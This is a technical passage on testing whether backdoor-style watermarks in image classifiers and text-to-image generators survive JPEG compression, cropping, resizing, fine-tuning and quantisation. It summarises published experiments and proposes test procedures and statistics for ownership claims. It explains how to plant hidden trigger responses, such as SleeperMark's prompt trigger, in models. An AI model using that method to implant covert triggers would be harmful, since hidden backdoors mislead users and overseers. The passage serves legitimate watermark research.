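$$q = \begin{cases} \dfrac{50}{Q}\, q_{\text{std}} & \text{if } Q \le 50 \\[2ex] \dfrac{200-2Q}{100}\, q_{\text{std}} & \text{if } Q > 50 \end{cases}$$

For brightness, the standard step size is 16 for a block's average and 99 for the finest checkerboard.

| JPEG quality | Step size for the block's average | Step size for the finest checkerboard |
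|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 | 20 |
| 75 | 8 | 50 |
| 50 | 16 | 99 |
| 20 | 40 | 248 |

Moderate JPEG compression preserves a faint trigger that is uniform across a block, but removes an equally faint one that alternates from pixel to pixel. If a trigger brightens every pixel in a block by 2 on the 0–255 scale, the coefficient for the block's average rises by 16, which is a full quantisation step at quality 50. If it instead brightens and darkens pixels by 2 in a chessboard pattern, its largest coefficient is only 13. JPEG rounds that to zero at any quality below about 87, unless the photograph has similar detail of its own.

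Whether a trigger survives JPEG compression also depends on the photograph's own coefficients. For example, a trigger might add 6 to a coefficient whose step size is 16. If the photograph's coefficient is 44, JPEG stores 48 with or without the trigger, and the trigger is lost. If the coefficient is 38, JPEG stores 32 without the trigger and 48 with it, so the difference grows from 6 to 16. Across many blocks with varied coefficients, the trigger shifts about 6 in 16 stored values by a full step, and the average difference is still 6. A model that combines evidence from the whole picture could therefore still recognise a faint, broad pattern. In most photographs, the coefficients for fine detail are close to zero, so JPEG nearly always rounds them to zero even after the trigger adds 6.

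### Which triggers are fragile

Faint patterns of fine detail should be the most fragile triggers, especially if they change only the colour. A high-contrast logo or an unrelated picture should survive JPEG compression much better, because its main coefficients are many times larger than JPEG's quantisation step sizes.

Kallas and Furon found that an earlier watermark, which faintly alters a few pixels, did not survive when images were JPEG-compressed before reaching the classifier. *ComMark* reports that random-noise triggers withstand cropping and rotation but fail under JPEG compression.

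Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, tested three kinds of nearly invisible trigger on CIFAR-10 with JPEG 2000, a related format. A trigger made of small frequency changes worked on only 12.35% of images, one that reduced the number of colours worked on 48.27%, and one that slightly warped the image worked on 75.09%, perhaps because warping moves whole shapes. These figures overstate the problem for a model owner, because the training images were compressed too and the models may never have learned the trigger properly. But removing fine detail from only the test images also made the triggers much less effective.

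A trigger in lower frequencies can still be too faint to be detected after JPEG compression. *Robust and Imperceptible Black-box DNN Watermarking Based on Fourier Perturbation Analysis* (2022) adds a faint pattern in the middle and low frequencies and trains the model to put every image with that pattern in an extra class. The table gives its results for a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10, with task accuracy measured on clean images at the same JPEG quality. The last column shows results for a model whose training data also included compressed clean images.

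| JPEG quality | Task accuracy | Trigger accuracy | Trigger accuracy with compressed images in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.32% | 97% | 97% |
| 80 | 87.95% | 87% | 96% |
| 60 | 83.76% | 35% | 71% |
| 40 | 75.64% | 3% | 7% |
| 20 | 61.28% | 0% | 0% |

The same model kept a much higher trigger accuracy when a filter removed only the high frequencies. One filter setting reduced task accuracy to 73.83% but left trigger accuracy at 82%. JPEG at quality 40 reduced task accuracy about as much but left trigger accuracy at 3%. The filter doesn't change the trigger's own frequencies, whereas JPEG rounds those too. Choosing lower frequencies for the trigger therefore helps only if the pattern is also strong enough to survive the rounding.

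An unmarked classifier with 10 classes can't output the extra eleventh class, so even the 15 matches out of 500 (3%) at quality 40 would be strong evidence of copying. The same match rate would not be evidence if all the triggers shared one of the ordinary labels.

Some triggers survive heavier compression. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) tests a detector of backdoored inputs on an image encoder and suggests that the trigger stops working only at a JPEG quality of about 20. The evidence is indirect. The detector flagged slightly fewer trigger images at that quality, but the images it missed did not produce the planted response.

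### The *ROSE* experiments

A photograph with a false label has no added pattern that JPEG could remove, but the model has to recognise each photograph individually. In *ROSE*, Kallas and Furon tested how well these triggers survive. They trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and adapted an ImageNet-trained VGG19 network to CIFAR-10. They planted 40, 64 or 128 triggers in each of the four networks. They trained the models on 80% of the training data and kept 10% for fine-tuning.

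Fine-tuning for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001 lowered trigger accuracy by at most 3.91 percentage points, or five triggers out of 128. Quantisation made almost no difference in any of the three forms tested: integer weights, integers throughout the calculation, and 16-bit floating-point weights. All three are mild, since even the integer weights keep 8 bits each. Setting weights to zero at random removed the watermark only when it also ruined the model's accuracy.

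JPEG compression reduced trigger accuracy more. The query images were compressed at qualities from 55 to 100 in steps of 5. Trigger accuracy barely changed on MNIST and fell by at most 9.4 points on Fashion-MNIST. It fell most on CIFAR-10 with the network trained from scratch. The last row of the table gives the number of matches that the binomial test requires for a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

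| JPEG quality | 40 triggers | 64 triggers | 128 triggers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 92.5% | 85.9% | 85.1% | 82.5–82.7% |
| 85 | 90.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% | 81.2–81.4% |
| 75 | 85.0% | 79.7% | 75.8% | 79.7–80.4% |
| 65 | 85.0% | 64.1% | 64.8% | 78.9–79.1% |
| 55 | 82.5% | 65.6% | 57.8% | 77.4–78.5% |
| Needed for detection | 13 (32.5%) | 18 (28.1%) | 28 (21.9%) | |

In the worst case, with 128 triggers at JPEG quality 55, trigger accuracy fell by 32 points and task accuracy was 6.4 points below that of the original model. The model still matched 74 of the 128 triggers, for a rarity (the p-value in bits) of 131, compared with 86 for the model with 40 triggers at the same quality. Planting more triggers gave stronger evidence even though a larger share of them failed.

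The larger sets may have lost more because the network had less spare capacity for each trigger, but the difference could also be chance, since there was only one model for each number of triggers. CIFAR-10 contains thousands of similar photographs with correct labels, so the model probably gives the secret label only to images very close to the one it memorised. Compression can change a trigger enough that the model predicts the true label instead. The pretrained network did better, with a trigger accuracy of at least 81.2% at every JPEG quality in the published results. Kallas and Furon attribute this to the more useful features it had already learned.

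This test probably degraded the images more than a typical upload would. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and they were compressed at that size. If a service compresses a photograph 1,024 pixels wide and then shrinks it to 32, each pixel that reaches the model is an average over 16 JPEG blocks, and most of the rounding errors cancel out. An owner with small trigger images could therefore enlarge them before sending them to a service that shrinks its uploads.

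Kallas and Furon did not test cropping. Such a test would be useful because cropping removes part of a memorised photograph and can change the position of the rest.

### A trigger made by compression

*ComMark* avoids the problem of fine detail by using missing detail as the trigger. To make a trigger image, the owner runs an ordinary photograph through the five JPEG steps at quality 90, which discards some of the finest detail across the whole picture. The owner does this to 10% of the training images and gives them all the same secret label.

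Compressing an already compressed picture again at the same quality hardly changes it, because its coefficients are already close to multiples of the step sizes. Stronger compression removes more detail. A crop may shift the 8-by-8 grid, but the remaining picture still lacks fine detail. This probably explains why *ComMark* reports high trigger accuracy after both JPEG and cropping.

The owner also trains the model on images processed in ten ordinary ways, including cropping, scaling, blurring and two other compression formats. Each processed image keeps its original label, which is the secret label for triggers and the true label for clean images, so the model learns to tell the trigger from similar changes. The table compares CIFAR-10 models trained with and without these examples, averaged over five runs. A false trigger is a processed clean image that the model assigns the secret label.

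| Processing | Trigger accuracy without and with the examples | False triggers without and with the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 98.72% and 99.88% | 17.26% and 10.33% |
| Scaling | 98.32% and 99.99% | 13.35% and 10.09% |
| JPEG 2000 | 82.59% and 95.30% | 34.98% and 14.50% |
| WebP | 55.79% and 88.56% | 27.96% and 18.99% |

With 10 classes, about 10% of clean images belong to the class used as the secret label, so a false-trigger rate of 10.33% after cropping means almost no false triggering. The highest rate in any of the tests was 18.99%, for WebP, but the WebP result on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, may be worse. There, 15.05% of clean WebP images received the secret label, while an unmarked model gave that label to only 2.32% of the trigger images.

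The false-trigger tests don't include ordinary JPEG, the format customers are most likely to upload and the one most likely to set off this trigger by accident. If a service compresses every upload, the owner's clean control images will also become triggers, so the owner can't compare them with the trigger images. Anyone who uses this kind of watermark should first test the marked model on clean photographs saved as JPEG files by several common programs.

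### What a crop removes

Whether a patch survives cropping depends mainly on where it is. If a service crops a 256 by 256 pixel image to its central 224 by 224 pixels, it cuts 16 pixels off each side, so a 16-pixel patch in the corner disappears completely.

If the owner places the patch at random, its left edge can be in any of 241 columns, and 209 of those keep its full width inside the crop. The same applies to its height, so the chance that the whole patch survives is

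$$\left(\frac{209}{241}\right)^2 \approx 0.75$$

The crop removes the whole patch in fewer than 2% of cases and part of it in another 23%. Only testing can show whether a partial patch still works.

Some programs crop images at a random position. A random 224-pixel crop keeps the whole corner patch only about once in 1,100 crops, but it always keeps the whole patch if the patch is in the centre. A random 112-pixel crop keeps the whole centred patch 45% of the time. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) proves that the centre is the best position for every crop size. An owner who worries about cropping should therefore avoid the corners, even though a patch in the centre is easier to notice.

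Cropping removes only the part of a whole-image pattern that falls outside the crop. It also removes the edges of a memorised photograph, and the effect depends on how much the model relied on those edges.

Many image classifiers already crop every input. A common routine for ImageNet models shrinks a picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 × 224 pixels. If the training program stamps a logo on the picture after this routine, the model learns to recognise the logo at the edge of the cropped picture. If the owner later puts the logo in the corner of a full-size upload, the crop will remove it before the picture reaches the model. The tester should therefore add the trigger to the full-size picture, before the model's usual preprocessing.

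### When resizing follows the crop

Most models need an input of fixed size, so software usually enlarges a cropped picture to its former dimensions. Enlarging a 224-pixel crop to 256 pixels makes everything in it 14% bigger. A 16-pixel-wide patch that was 40 pixels from the left edge is now about 18 pixels wide and 27 pixels from the edge. The model may no longer recognise the patch, even though none of it was cropped out.

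Moving a backdoor trigger by a few pixels can make it much less reliable. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* by Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image worked every time, but it worked less than half the time when they moved it by two or three pixels. When they shrank the whole picture by four pixels and filled the border with black, the patch worked on fewer than 2% of images, although nothing had been cut off. Training with randomly flipped and shrunk triggers brought the rate back to 100%, so the sensitivity comes from always showing the model the patch in the same place during training.

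*Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful comparison for patterns that cover the whole image. Their model edits pictures from written instructions, but returns a fixed picture when the input contains a hidden mark. They made the marks with two existing tools, StegaStamp and RoSteALS, and tested each kind of processing separately.

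| Processing of the query image | Success with StegaStamp | Success with RoSteALS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 89.4% |
| Erasing part of the picture | 92.6% | 90.6% |
| JPEG compression | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Cropping, then resizing | 19.7% | 3.2% |

Erasing part of the picture did little harm, so these triggers can work without every pixel. Cropping probably did much more damage because the resizing changed the scale and position of everything left. Reporting only the average of these results would hide the fact that cropping was the one common change that nearly disabled the trigger.

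Resizing harms some triggers more than others. *Free Fine-tuning* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses carefully chosen photograph backgrounds as triggers for ImageNet classifiers. After scaling by a factor of 0.7, trigger accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 34.5% and 44.7%, depending on the network. Unmarked models gave the expected label for at most 0.1% of the triggers, so the watermark should still be detectable. A competing scheme that wrote "TEST" on the picture had a trigger accuracy of 91.3% after scaling, which sometimes enlarged the word and made it easier to recognise.

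Cropping also misaligns watermarks in generated pictures. *PP-Mark* (2026) crops pictures to 75% of their area and resizes them, then searches for the shift that realigns the mark. With this search, it detects the mark in 87% of pictures from one generator and 74% from another, at a false-positive rate of at most 1%. An owner who queries a classifier can't realign the picture after the service has cropped it, but can add a border beforehand. If the service takes the central 224 pixels of a 256-pixel picture, the owner can put a 16-pixel border around a 224-pixel trigger, and the crop will remove only the border.

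### A test procedure

The tester should add the trigger to a picture of the size customers would upload, compress or crop it, and then run the model's usual preprocessing. A separate test at the model's input size, like the one in *ROSE*, is harsher, but its results are easier to compare across papers. The report should state which test was run and which JPEG program was used, because programs can use different quantisation tables for the same quality setting.

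A reasonable sweep would cover JPEG qualities of 95, 85, 75, 60, 40 and 20, and centre crops that keep 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 50% of each side. One crop size isn't enough, because the damage doesn't always increase steadily. *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) tests a watermark in generated pictures, and JPEG compression hardly affected it, even at quality 10. Cropping 5% off the picture didn't affect it either, so a tester who tried only that crop would have called the watermark robust to cropping. But one of the paper's detection measures fell from 1 to 0.103 when the crop removed 10%, then to 0.012 at 15%, and rose again to 0.107 at 20%.

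To separate the effects of cropping and resizing, the tester can make three versions of each trigger:

| Version | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Grey out the border that a crop would remove | Content is lost, but the rest stays in place |
| Shrink the whole picture and fill the border with grey | Scale and position change, but only fine detail is lost |
| Crop the picture and enlarge it to its former size | Content is lost, and scale and position change |

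If only the first version works, training with resized triggers should help. If only the second works, the owner needs to move the trigger or spread it over more of the image.

The tester should report results for JPEG and cropping separately before combining them. *BadCLIP++* instead combines noise, JPEG and centre cropping in one setting. A combined test is still necessary because a phone or website may crop a picture and then compress it. If 85% of triggers survive compression and 80% survive cropping, about 68% should survive both, provided the two effects are independent. A much lower result would mean that each change weakens triggers that the other then breaks. Testing 40 triggers at every combination of six JPEG qualities and five crop sizes takes only 1,200 queries.

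Clean images need the same processing as the trigger images. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, none of the clean images set off the StegaStamp version before processing, but 8.3% did after JPEG compression. Anyone who processed only the trigger images would have missed this. The tester should also send the processed triggers to unmarked models because, as with quantisation, any threshold that isn't based on random labels has to be measured again.

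A model's accuracy on processed clean images helps show whether a service would realistically use that processing. *Mask and Restore* (2023) applied several changes to CIFAR-10 images carrying a 2-by-2-pixel trigger patch. Mild changes, such as weak blur and reduced size, left the trigger working. Stronger changes weakened it but also cut accuracy on clean images to an unacceptable level, and a service has little reason to process its customers' pictures that heavily. If a service would accept an accuracy loss of at most five points, the VGG19 results for the faint frequency pattern are realistic at JPEG quality 80, where 87% of triggers worked, but not at quality 60, where 35% did.

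After any failure, the tester should send the original triggers to the same model. If they still work, the watermark is intact and the owner needs a better query, perhaps with a larger or more central trigger. When checking a suspected service, the owner might send two versions of each trigger and count a match if either produces the secret label. This gives an unmarked model two opportunities per trigger to match by chance, so with 40 random labels and 10 classes, the owner needs 19 matches instead of 13 for a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

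## Testing image generators, whose outputs are compressed and cropped

The owner of a text-to-image generator usually chooses a word or phrase as the trigger, which reaches the model intact unless the service filters or rewrites prompts. Compression and cropping affect the picture after the model has generated it.

Because compression and cropping change the pictures and not the model, the tester can generate the pictures once, save them in a lossless format, and apply every JPEG quality and crop size to the same files. If the watermark is readable in the saved originals but not in the processed copies, the model still has its secret response. An owner who checks a suspected service never sees the originals, so can't make this comparison. But the owner can collect as many different pictures from the same prompt as the budget allows, because each query starts from fresh random noise.

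### A rare prompt with a preset picture

The simplest design trains the generator to produce one preset picture in response to a rare prompt. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, did this with Stable Diffusion, a generator whose weights anyone can download. Their trigger was "[V]", and the preset pictures included a toy and a QR code. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on a single pair of prompt and picture, which took 15 minutes on four GPUs and required none of the original training images.

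Training on one pair soon spoiled the model's other pictures, so they added a penalty for changing the weights. If $L_w$ is the error on the preset picture, $\theta$ the weights and $\hat\theta$ their original values, the method minimises

$$L_w(\theta) + \lambda \|\theta - \hat\theta\|_1$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$, the trigger produced a QR code that scanned, and ordinary prompts still gave good pictures. With a much larger $\lambda$, the model stayed so close to the original that the trigger produced a meaningless code. When the trigger was "A photo of [V]", ordinary prompts that contained "a photo of" began to produce the watermark picture.

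Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned watermarked models with DreamBooth, which teaches a generator a new subject from a few photographs. The preset pictures still appeared, but their colours and small details changed. They published examples but no detection rate, so whether the watermark counts as detected depends on who or what checks the pictures. A person would recognise the toy, but a program that compares pixels might not.

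### A hidden message in an ordinary picture

A preset picture is also conspicuous, since it has nothing to do with the prompt. *SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead puts the trigger "\*[Z]&" in front of an ordinary prompt. If the prompt asks for a dog, the model returns a normal-looking picture of a dog with a 48-bit message hidden in it. Without the trigger, the picture contains no message.

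Stable Diffusion works on a compressed form of the picture, the latent, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Wang and colleagues first trained two small networks on 10,000 photographs. One turns the message into a fixed pattern $\delta$ to add to a latent, and the other recovers the message from a picture's latent. They then trained the generator to add $\delta$ itself whenever the trigger is present.

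A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, with the step number $t$ falling to zero. At each step, its prediction implies an estimate $\hat z$ of the finished latent. With subscript $\theta$ for the model in training and 0 for the original model, the loss is

$$\eta\, w(t)\left\|\hat z_\theta^{\text{trigger}} - (\hat z_0^{\text{trigger}} + \delta)\right\|^2 + (1-w(t))\left\|\hat z_\theta^{\text{trigger}} - \hat z_0^{\text{trigger}}\right\|^2 + \left\|\hat z_\theta^{\text{plain}} - \hat z_0^{\text{plain}}\right\|^2$$

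The first term trains the model to add the pattern, and the other two keep everything else unchanged. The weight $w(t)$ rises from 0.12 at step 450 to 0.5 at step 250 and 0.88 at step 50, so the model adds the pattern mostly near the end, when the picture's contents have largely settled.

They also marked DeepFloyd-IF, which works directly on pixels and enlarges a small picture in two stages. They put the message in the first enlarging stage because a message in the small picture would be hard to preserve through a 16-fold enlargement.

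Shi, Li and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Semantic Prompts*) present a more recent design in which words in the prompt specify the 48-bit message itself, so that a provider can record which customer requested each picture. They report that the message survives common image processing and the model changes they tried.

### How many bits have to match

If a picture has no watermark, each bit that the owner reads from it should match the secret message half the time. The binomial test for random labels then applies, with 48 bits in place of the triggers:

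$$P(M \ge m) = \frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{i=m}^{48}\binom{48}{i}$$

| Matching bits | Share of the message | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 38 | 79% | 0.00003 |
| 40 | 83% | 0.0000017 |
| 41 | 85% | 0.0000003 |

A false-positive rate of at most 1 in 1,000,000 per picture therefore requires 41 matches, since 40 just misses it.

The supplement to *SleeperMark* checks the assumption behind this formula on 10,000 ordinary photographs. Each of the 48 bits came out as 1 about half the time, and the bits were almost uncorrelated. This supports the formula. However, pictures from unmarked generators would have been a more relevant sample, since an innocent company would return those.

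Wang and colleagues average the results over many pictures but don't say what average would justify a claim against a model. The owner can set a cut-off without assuming that the pictures are independent, provided the message is random. Averaged over all possible messages, the expected share of an unmarked model's pictures that match is $3.1 \times 10^{-7}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a share $q$ of them match is then at most

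$$\frac{3.1 \times 10^{-7}}{q}$$

The false-positive rate per model is at most 0.6 in a million if the owner requires half the pictures to match, and about 3 in a million if the owner requires only one in ten.

The network that reads the message is part of the key. A dishonest claimant could train a new network to find a chosen message in a competitor's pictures, so an owner should commit to the reading network, the trigger and the message before releasing the model.

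### Customising the marked generator

Wang and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures for each measurement. Before any fine-tuning, the marked Stable Diffusion (version 1.4) had a bit accuracy of 99.24% and a true-positive rate, the share of its pictures that reached the threshold, of 99.9%. For DeepFloyd the figures were 96.35% and 97.3%. If DeepFloyd's wrong bits had fallen at random, fewer than one picture in 2,000 would have missed the threshold, but about one in 37 did. The errors must cluster in certain pictures, so bit accuracy can't replace the true-positive rate.

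They then customised the marked Stable Diffusion in three ways:

- LoRA adapters of several sizes (ranks) learned a cartoon style from about 1,200 pictures, at a learning rate of 0.0001.
- DreamBooth learned five subjects, one at a time, by changing all the weights of the main network at a learning rate of 0.000005.
- ControlNet, an add-on that makes the picture follow an outline, trained on a large photograph collection at a learning rate of 0.00001.

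The table gives the share of pictures detected at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000,000 per picture. It includes Zhao and colleagues' preset picture and AquaLoRA, a watermark that hides 48 bits in every picture without a trigger.

| Customisation | Steps | *SleeperMark* | Preset picture | AquaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.9% | 88.3% | 98.0% |
| LoRA, rank 20 | 200 | 99.8% | 74.2% | 0.1% |
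| LoRA, rank 20 | 2,000 | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 640 | 200 | 99.7% | 13.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 640 | 2,000 | 98.0% | 0% | 0% |
| DreamBooth | 200 | 99.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| DreamBooth | 400 | 98.7% | 46.8% | 0.5% |
| DreamBooth | 1,000 | 93.4% | 21.0% | 0.3% |
| ControlNet | 50 | 99.8% | 87.2% | 0% |
| ControlNet | 500 | 97.9% | 6.7% | 0% |
| ControlNet | 20,000 | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |

These tests are realistic because the models learned their new tasks. After 2,000 steps at rank 80, for example, the generator drew a convincing cartoon rabbit, and 99.3% of triggered pictures still passed. ControlNet needs up to 10,000 steps to learn to follow outlines, so only the model in its last row resembles a finished product.

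DreamBooth degraded the message fastest. Wang and colleagues attribute this to DreamBooth changing all the weights. They used its standard setting, which also trains on general pictures of the same kind of subject so that the model doesn't forget what others of that kind look like. Without those pictures, bit accuracy fell much faster, but after 600 steps the model could only reproduce its few training photographs.

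The 21.0% for the preset picture after DreamBooth would still be strong evidence against a suspect. It corresponds to about 1,000 matches in 5,000 pictures, whereas an unmarked model would be expected to produce 0.005 at the stated false-positive rate. However, the figure is an average over five models, so the picture may have survived in one and vanished from the other four. This could also explain why Zhao and colleagues could show surviving examples.

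The comparison may understate how well the preset picture can work, because *SleeperMark* used a weight penalty of $10^{-7}$, while Zhao and colleagues had settled on $10^{-3}$. However, the two programs may scale the penalty differently.

For DeepFloyd, the message also survived up to 1,500 steps of LoRA training. Training only the stage that generates the small image had almost no effect on the message, because the message is in a later stage. The test of the marked stage itself was mild, with a learning rate of 0.000001, a hundredth of the rate used for LoRA on Stable Diffusion.

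### Why the message might outlast customisation

One explanation is that nobody's training data contain the trigger. Lee, Koo and Kwak (2026), in *CSF*, argue that fine-tuning mainly changes a model's answers to prompts like those in the new data, and so leaves its answers to rare prompts nearly intact. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the preset picture disappeared in the same tests even though its trigger is equally rare.

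Wang and colleagues think the difference lies in what the model has to store. A preset picture is one more thing the model can draw, like a cartoon ninja or a customer's dog, and it competes with them for capacity. The hidden message is the same small change in every picture. Because the model was trained to add it to thousands of different scenes, it should treat the trigger as separate from the subject, so changing the subject or style should do little harm to the watermark.

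They offer this as a hypothesis, with some evidence from the weights. After fine-tuning a whole marked model on ordinary photographs, they compared how much each weight changed during fine-tuning with how much it had changed during watermarking. The changes that worked against the watermark were mainly in layers that had contributed little to it. However, their measure divides the fine-tuning change by the watermarking change, so a layer that barely changed during watermarking will tend to show a large effect anyway. A better test would restore the original weights in the layers thought to hold the message and check whether the message disappears.

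Later work has tested the claim only indirectly. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured detection of both trigger designs at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000,000 while changing the weights at random. Detection of the *SleeperMark* message dropped noticeably once the change to each weight reached about 0.009. A much smaller change had the same effect when made in the most damaging direction. Neither kind of change is customisation, and two of the researchers had also worked on *SleeperMark*, so this is not an independent repeat of the original result.

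*Awakening the Hydra* (2026) found that fine-tuning gradually weakens a prompt-triggered response, and that LoRA weakens it less than full fine-tuning does. That difference fits the faster decline under DreamBooth. *RoMa* (Xie, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes existing watermarks for diffusion models as often vulnerable to fine-tuning and proposes a smoother training method to protect them.

Qi and colleagues also found that both triggers stand out from normal text. They scored each prompt by how improbable its least likely word was under a language model, and both triggers scored about 96%. The scale starts at 50%, so this score isn't the share of triggers a service would catch. Still, a service might reject such prompts, so a tester should record whether the service accepted the trigger, and send the same prompts without the trigger as a control.

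### Compressing and cropping the returned picture

Wang and colleagues processed the pictures from both marked models in eight ways. These included resizing, in which they shrank each picture to half its width and height and enlarged it again, and JPEG compression at a quality of 50.

| Processing | Stable Diffusion, bits correct and pictures detected | DeepFloyd, bits correct and pictures detected |
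|---|---|---|
| None | 99.24% and 99.9% | 96.35% and 97.3% |
| JPEG | 98.01% and 99.6% | 95.26% and 95.7% |
| Resizing | 99.10% and 99.8% | 96.12% and 97.0% |
| Random noise | 91.70% and 88.9% | 90.45% and 85.3% |

Blur, sharpening and changes of colour or brightness also did little damage to the watermark. JPEG at quality 50 is harsher compression than most websites would use, so moderate compression should not be a problem.

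They did not test cropping, but there is reason to expect it to interfere with detection. The pattern $\delta$ has a fixed position on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels of a 512-pixel picture. A central crop that keeps 95% of each side removes about 13 pixels from every edge, or more than one and a half cells, and enlarging the cropped picture stretches the remaining pattern. The Stable Diffusion reader was not trained on processed pictures. The DeepFloyd reader was trained on pictures altered by blur, noise, colour changes and JPEG compression, but not by cropping.

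An owner could undo the damage by testing many positions and scales until the message appears, but each attempt adds another chance of a false match. With 100 attempts per picture, the owner would need 43 matching bits instead of 41 to keep the false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000,000.

The result for the preset picture was 88.3% after every kind of processing. Presumably the generator either draws the picture well enough to pass easily or draws something completely different, so a small loss of quality doesn't affect the result. Cropping should also be easier to handle, because the owner knows the whole picture and can line up the cropped copy with it.

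### Marks that need no trigger

If a generator marks every picture, the owner can check pictures found online without querying the service. Zhao and colleagues did this for generators that take no text prompt, by hiding a 64-bit string in all the training images. After they blanked out a random half of the pixels, 86% to 89% of the bits were still correct, depending on the dataset. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000,000 requires 51 of the 64 bits (80%) to be correct, so a typical picture would still pass. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean training images left at least 98.7% of the bits correct, but those images were of the kind the generator already made. AquaLoRA's message was almost gone after 200 steps of fine-tuning on a new style.

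*AngelFingerprint* marks edited pictures with a description of the edit. If a customer asks an image editor to "change the tree into cherry blossom", the model hides a vector of 768 numbers representing that instruction in the edited picture. A private reader recovers the vector and compares it with 200 candidate instructions. Random guessing would rank the correct instruction first 0.5% of the time.

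| Processing of the edited picture | Right instruction ranked first |
|---|---|
| None | 86.0% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 86.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 81.0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 63.0% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 43.0% |
| Crop that keeps 95% | 85.5% |
| Crop that keeps 70% | 74.5% |
| Crop that keeps 95%, then resizing | 1.0% |
| Crop that keeps 70%, then resizing | 1.0% |

The watermark resists JPEG by design. Its reader divides the picture into the same 8-by-8 blocks as JPEG and uses only 26 of the 64 patterns in each block, leaving out the finest detail. Resizing changes the scale of those patterns and moves them off the grid, so even a 5% crop destroys the signal if the service then enlarges the picture.

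The good results for plain cropping may also depend on the crops lining up with the block grid. The test pictures were 640 pixels wide. If the crops were central and the percentages refer to side length, they removed 16, 32, 64 or 96 pixels from every edge. These are all multiples of 8, so the blocks would have stayed aligned. A crop of 13 pixels might do more damage and would be easy to test.

The *AngelFingerprint* reader can also detect whether a picture has the watermark at all, because its output is much larger when the watermark is present. A simple threshold on this output detected all 200 marked pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%. The experiment used only 400 unmarked pictures, too few to test whether the method would work at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

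Fine-tuning steadily weakened this watermark. When a new LoRA adapter was trained on 20 pictures, the correct instruction ranked first for 84.0% of edits after 50 steps, 65.0% after 200 and 57.5% after 300. This is still useful evidence if the owner has several pictures from the same service. If the candidates are ranked at random for unmarked pictures, the correct instruction would rank first for three or more pictures out of 10 about once in 70,000 times.

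An owner who never planted a watermark can instead try to identify a model by what it tends to draw. Lee and colleagues send a generator 42 vague prompts, such as a request for a dangerous animal, and record what appears in the pictures. This takes 1,260 pictures and costs about $50. They correctly matched 13 fine-tuned models to their originals, but each match was a choice among six known families. The test doesn't measure the false-positive rate for models outside those families.

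### Quantised generators

Very few published experiments test a watermark in a quantised image generator. The clearest figures are for *AngelFingerprint*, which has no trigger. With 8-bit weights, the right instruction still ranked first for 86.0% of edits, and the pictures were as good as before. With 4-bit weights, this fell to 50.5%, but a standard measure of the pictures' distance from real ones rose from 14.3 to 164.4, so the editor was too damaged to count as a test of the watermark. Wang and colleagues do not report testing quantised weights for either of their marked models.

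The random weight changes in *Cert-LAS* allow a rough estimate of how *SleeperMark* would respond to quantisation. If the rounded values are evenly spaced, the typical rounding error is about 0.002 times the largest weight at 8 bits and 0.04 times the largest weight at 4 bits. For the error to reach 0.009, where detection began to drop, the largest weight would have to be about 4 at 8 bits but only 0.22 at 4 bits. The message should therefore survive 8-bit rounding, while the 4-bit result would depend on how many weights share a scale. This estimate treats rounding errors as random and ignores rounding of the values inside the network, so it can't replace a test.

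A test of quantisation should give the full-precision and quantised copies the same prompts and starting noise, so that any difference comes from the rounding. It should also cover other settings that a service changes to save time. In *SleeperMark*, cutting the denoising steps from 50 to 15 lowered bit accuracy from 99.24% to 95.38%, a larger drop than JPEG compression caused. At that accuracy, the average number of correct bits is still well above the 41 needed, but a quantised copy that runs in 15 steps and returns JPEG files would lose some bits to each change.

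## Judging published claims of robustness

Papers often call a watermark robust on less evidence than an owner would need. A reader can check whether a paper compares several schemes under the same rules, and whether it reports detection at a stated false-positive rate (FPR). Lukas and colleagues made such a comparison of eleven watermarking schemes in 2021. *BadCLIP++*, from February 2026, tests only one watermark but reports detection at an intended FPR of 1 in 10,000.

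### Eleven schemes under one set of rules

Seven of the eleven schemes plant a secret response that the owner checks by sending queries. They include Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures, the three kinds of trigger from Molloy, Zhang and colleagues, EWE, and two schemes that use adversarially altered images. Three others write a mark into the weights or the values passed between layers. In the last scheme, the service gives a few false answers, so that any copy trained on its answers learns the false ones too.

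Lukas and colleagues embedded watermarks in classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They counted a watermark as removed only if its score fell below the scheme's threshold and the altered model's accuracy fell by no more than five percentage points. The second condition excludes models too damaged to use.

They tried several settings of each scheme and several strengths of each change. For setting $i$ and strength $j$, let $V_{ij}$ be 0 if the watermark survives or the copy is too damaged, and the copy's accuracy otherwise. They judge a scheme by

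$$\min_i \max_j V_{ij}$$

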